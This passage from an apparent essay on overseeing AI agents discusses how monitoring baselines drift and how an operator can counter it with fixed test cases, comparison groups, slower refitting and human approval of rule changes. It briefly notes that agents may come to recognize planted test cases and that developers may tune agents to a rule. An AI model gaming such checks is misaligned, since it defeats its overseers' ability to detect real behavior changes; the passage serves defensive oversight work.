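The simplest remedy for a moving baseline is a fixed reference standard. The operator can keep a snapshot of the agent's behavior when it was first approved, along with a set of cases that people have agreed how to handle. If the alarm compared the skipped lookups with the original 5%, it would go off in the fourth week. The operator can also give reviewers the same planted cases every few months to see whether they have become more lenient.

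A fixed set of test cases, however, can become less reliable over time. A new refund policy can make an old correct answer wrong, and agents or reviewers may come to recognize the cases. When the operator replaces some of them, it should run the old and new sets side by side for a while. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the results came from the agent or from the new cases.

A fixed standard shows that behavior changed but not whether the rule caused it. To find the cause, the operator needs a comparison group. It could keep a randomly chosen tenth of its agents under the old rule and run the same random audits on both groups. If failures rise equally in both, something other than the rule is probably the cause. The operator should put all of a developer's agents in the same group, because a developer with agents in both might tune them all to the new rule.

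Comparison groups need a lot of data. The operator would have to audit about 3,800 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%. At five minutes per audit, the two groups would take almost 640 hours. Using comparison groups also means keeping some agents under a rule that the operator believes is worse.

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test that doesn't need a permanent comparison group. Their software divides cases into groups, assigns each group an arbitrary prediction and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If the mix of cases changes in step with the swaps, the predictions are probably causing the change.

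In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test worked better when the feedback was stronger and the intervals were longer. With no feedback, it still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, far above the 1% expected from its significance level. In a permission system, making arbitrary predictions would mean deliberately giving some agents the wrong permissions, so the method is suitable only for harmless actions.

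Slower refitting takes less work but solves only part of the problem. If the operator moves the minimum length only a tenth of the way to each newly fitted value, the second minimum at *e* = 1.2 is 44.8 words instead of 88. The minimum still grows without limit, but the operator has more time to notice. Small steps can stabilize a rule that swings too far in each direction, which happens in the one-number case when *e* is below −1. However, they also make the operator slower to respond to real changes, such as a new kind of fraud.

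Keeping older data in each refit has a similar effect. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, in one class of problems, averaging the two latest sets of records lets refitting converge with feedback up to about 15% stronger. In the one-number case, though, this average helps only when the minimum swings back and forth, and the minimum still diverges whenever *e* is above 1. Older data may also include records earned by an earlier model.

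The operator can also require a person to approve every change to the rule. These changes would be rare, so approvers would have more time for each one than for each tool call. But they may compare each proposal only with the current version. If they approve a one-point cut in a threshold every quarter, a threshold of 90 falls to 80 in two and a half years, although nobody agreed to a ten-point cut. Each request should therefore show the total change since the original rule, and a large total should require a second approver.

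A rule with a known loophole shouldn't stay in force while staff wait for approval to fix it. The operator could let staff tighten the rule immediately and require prior approval only for changes that loosen it. Tightening can also drift, as the growing word limit did, so an emergency restriction should expire after a few weeks unless someone approves it.
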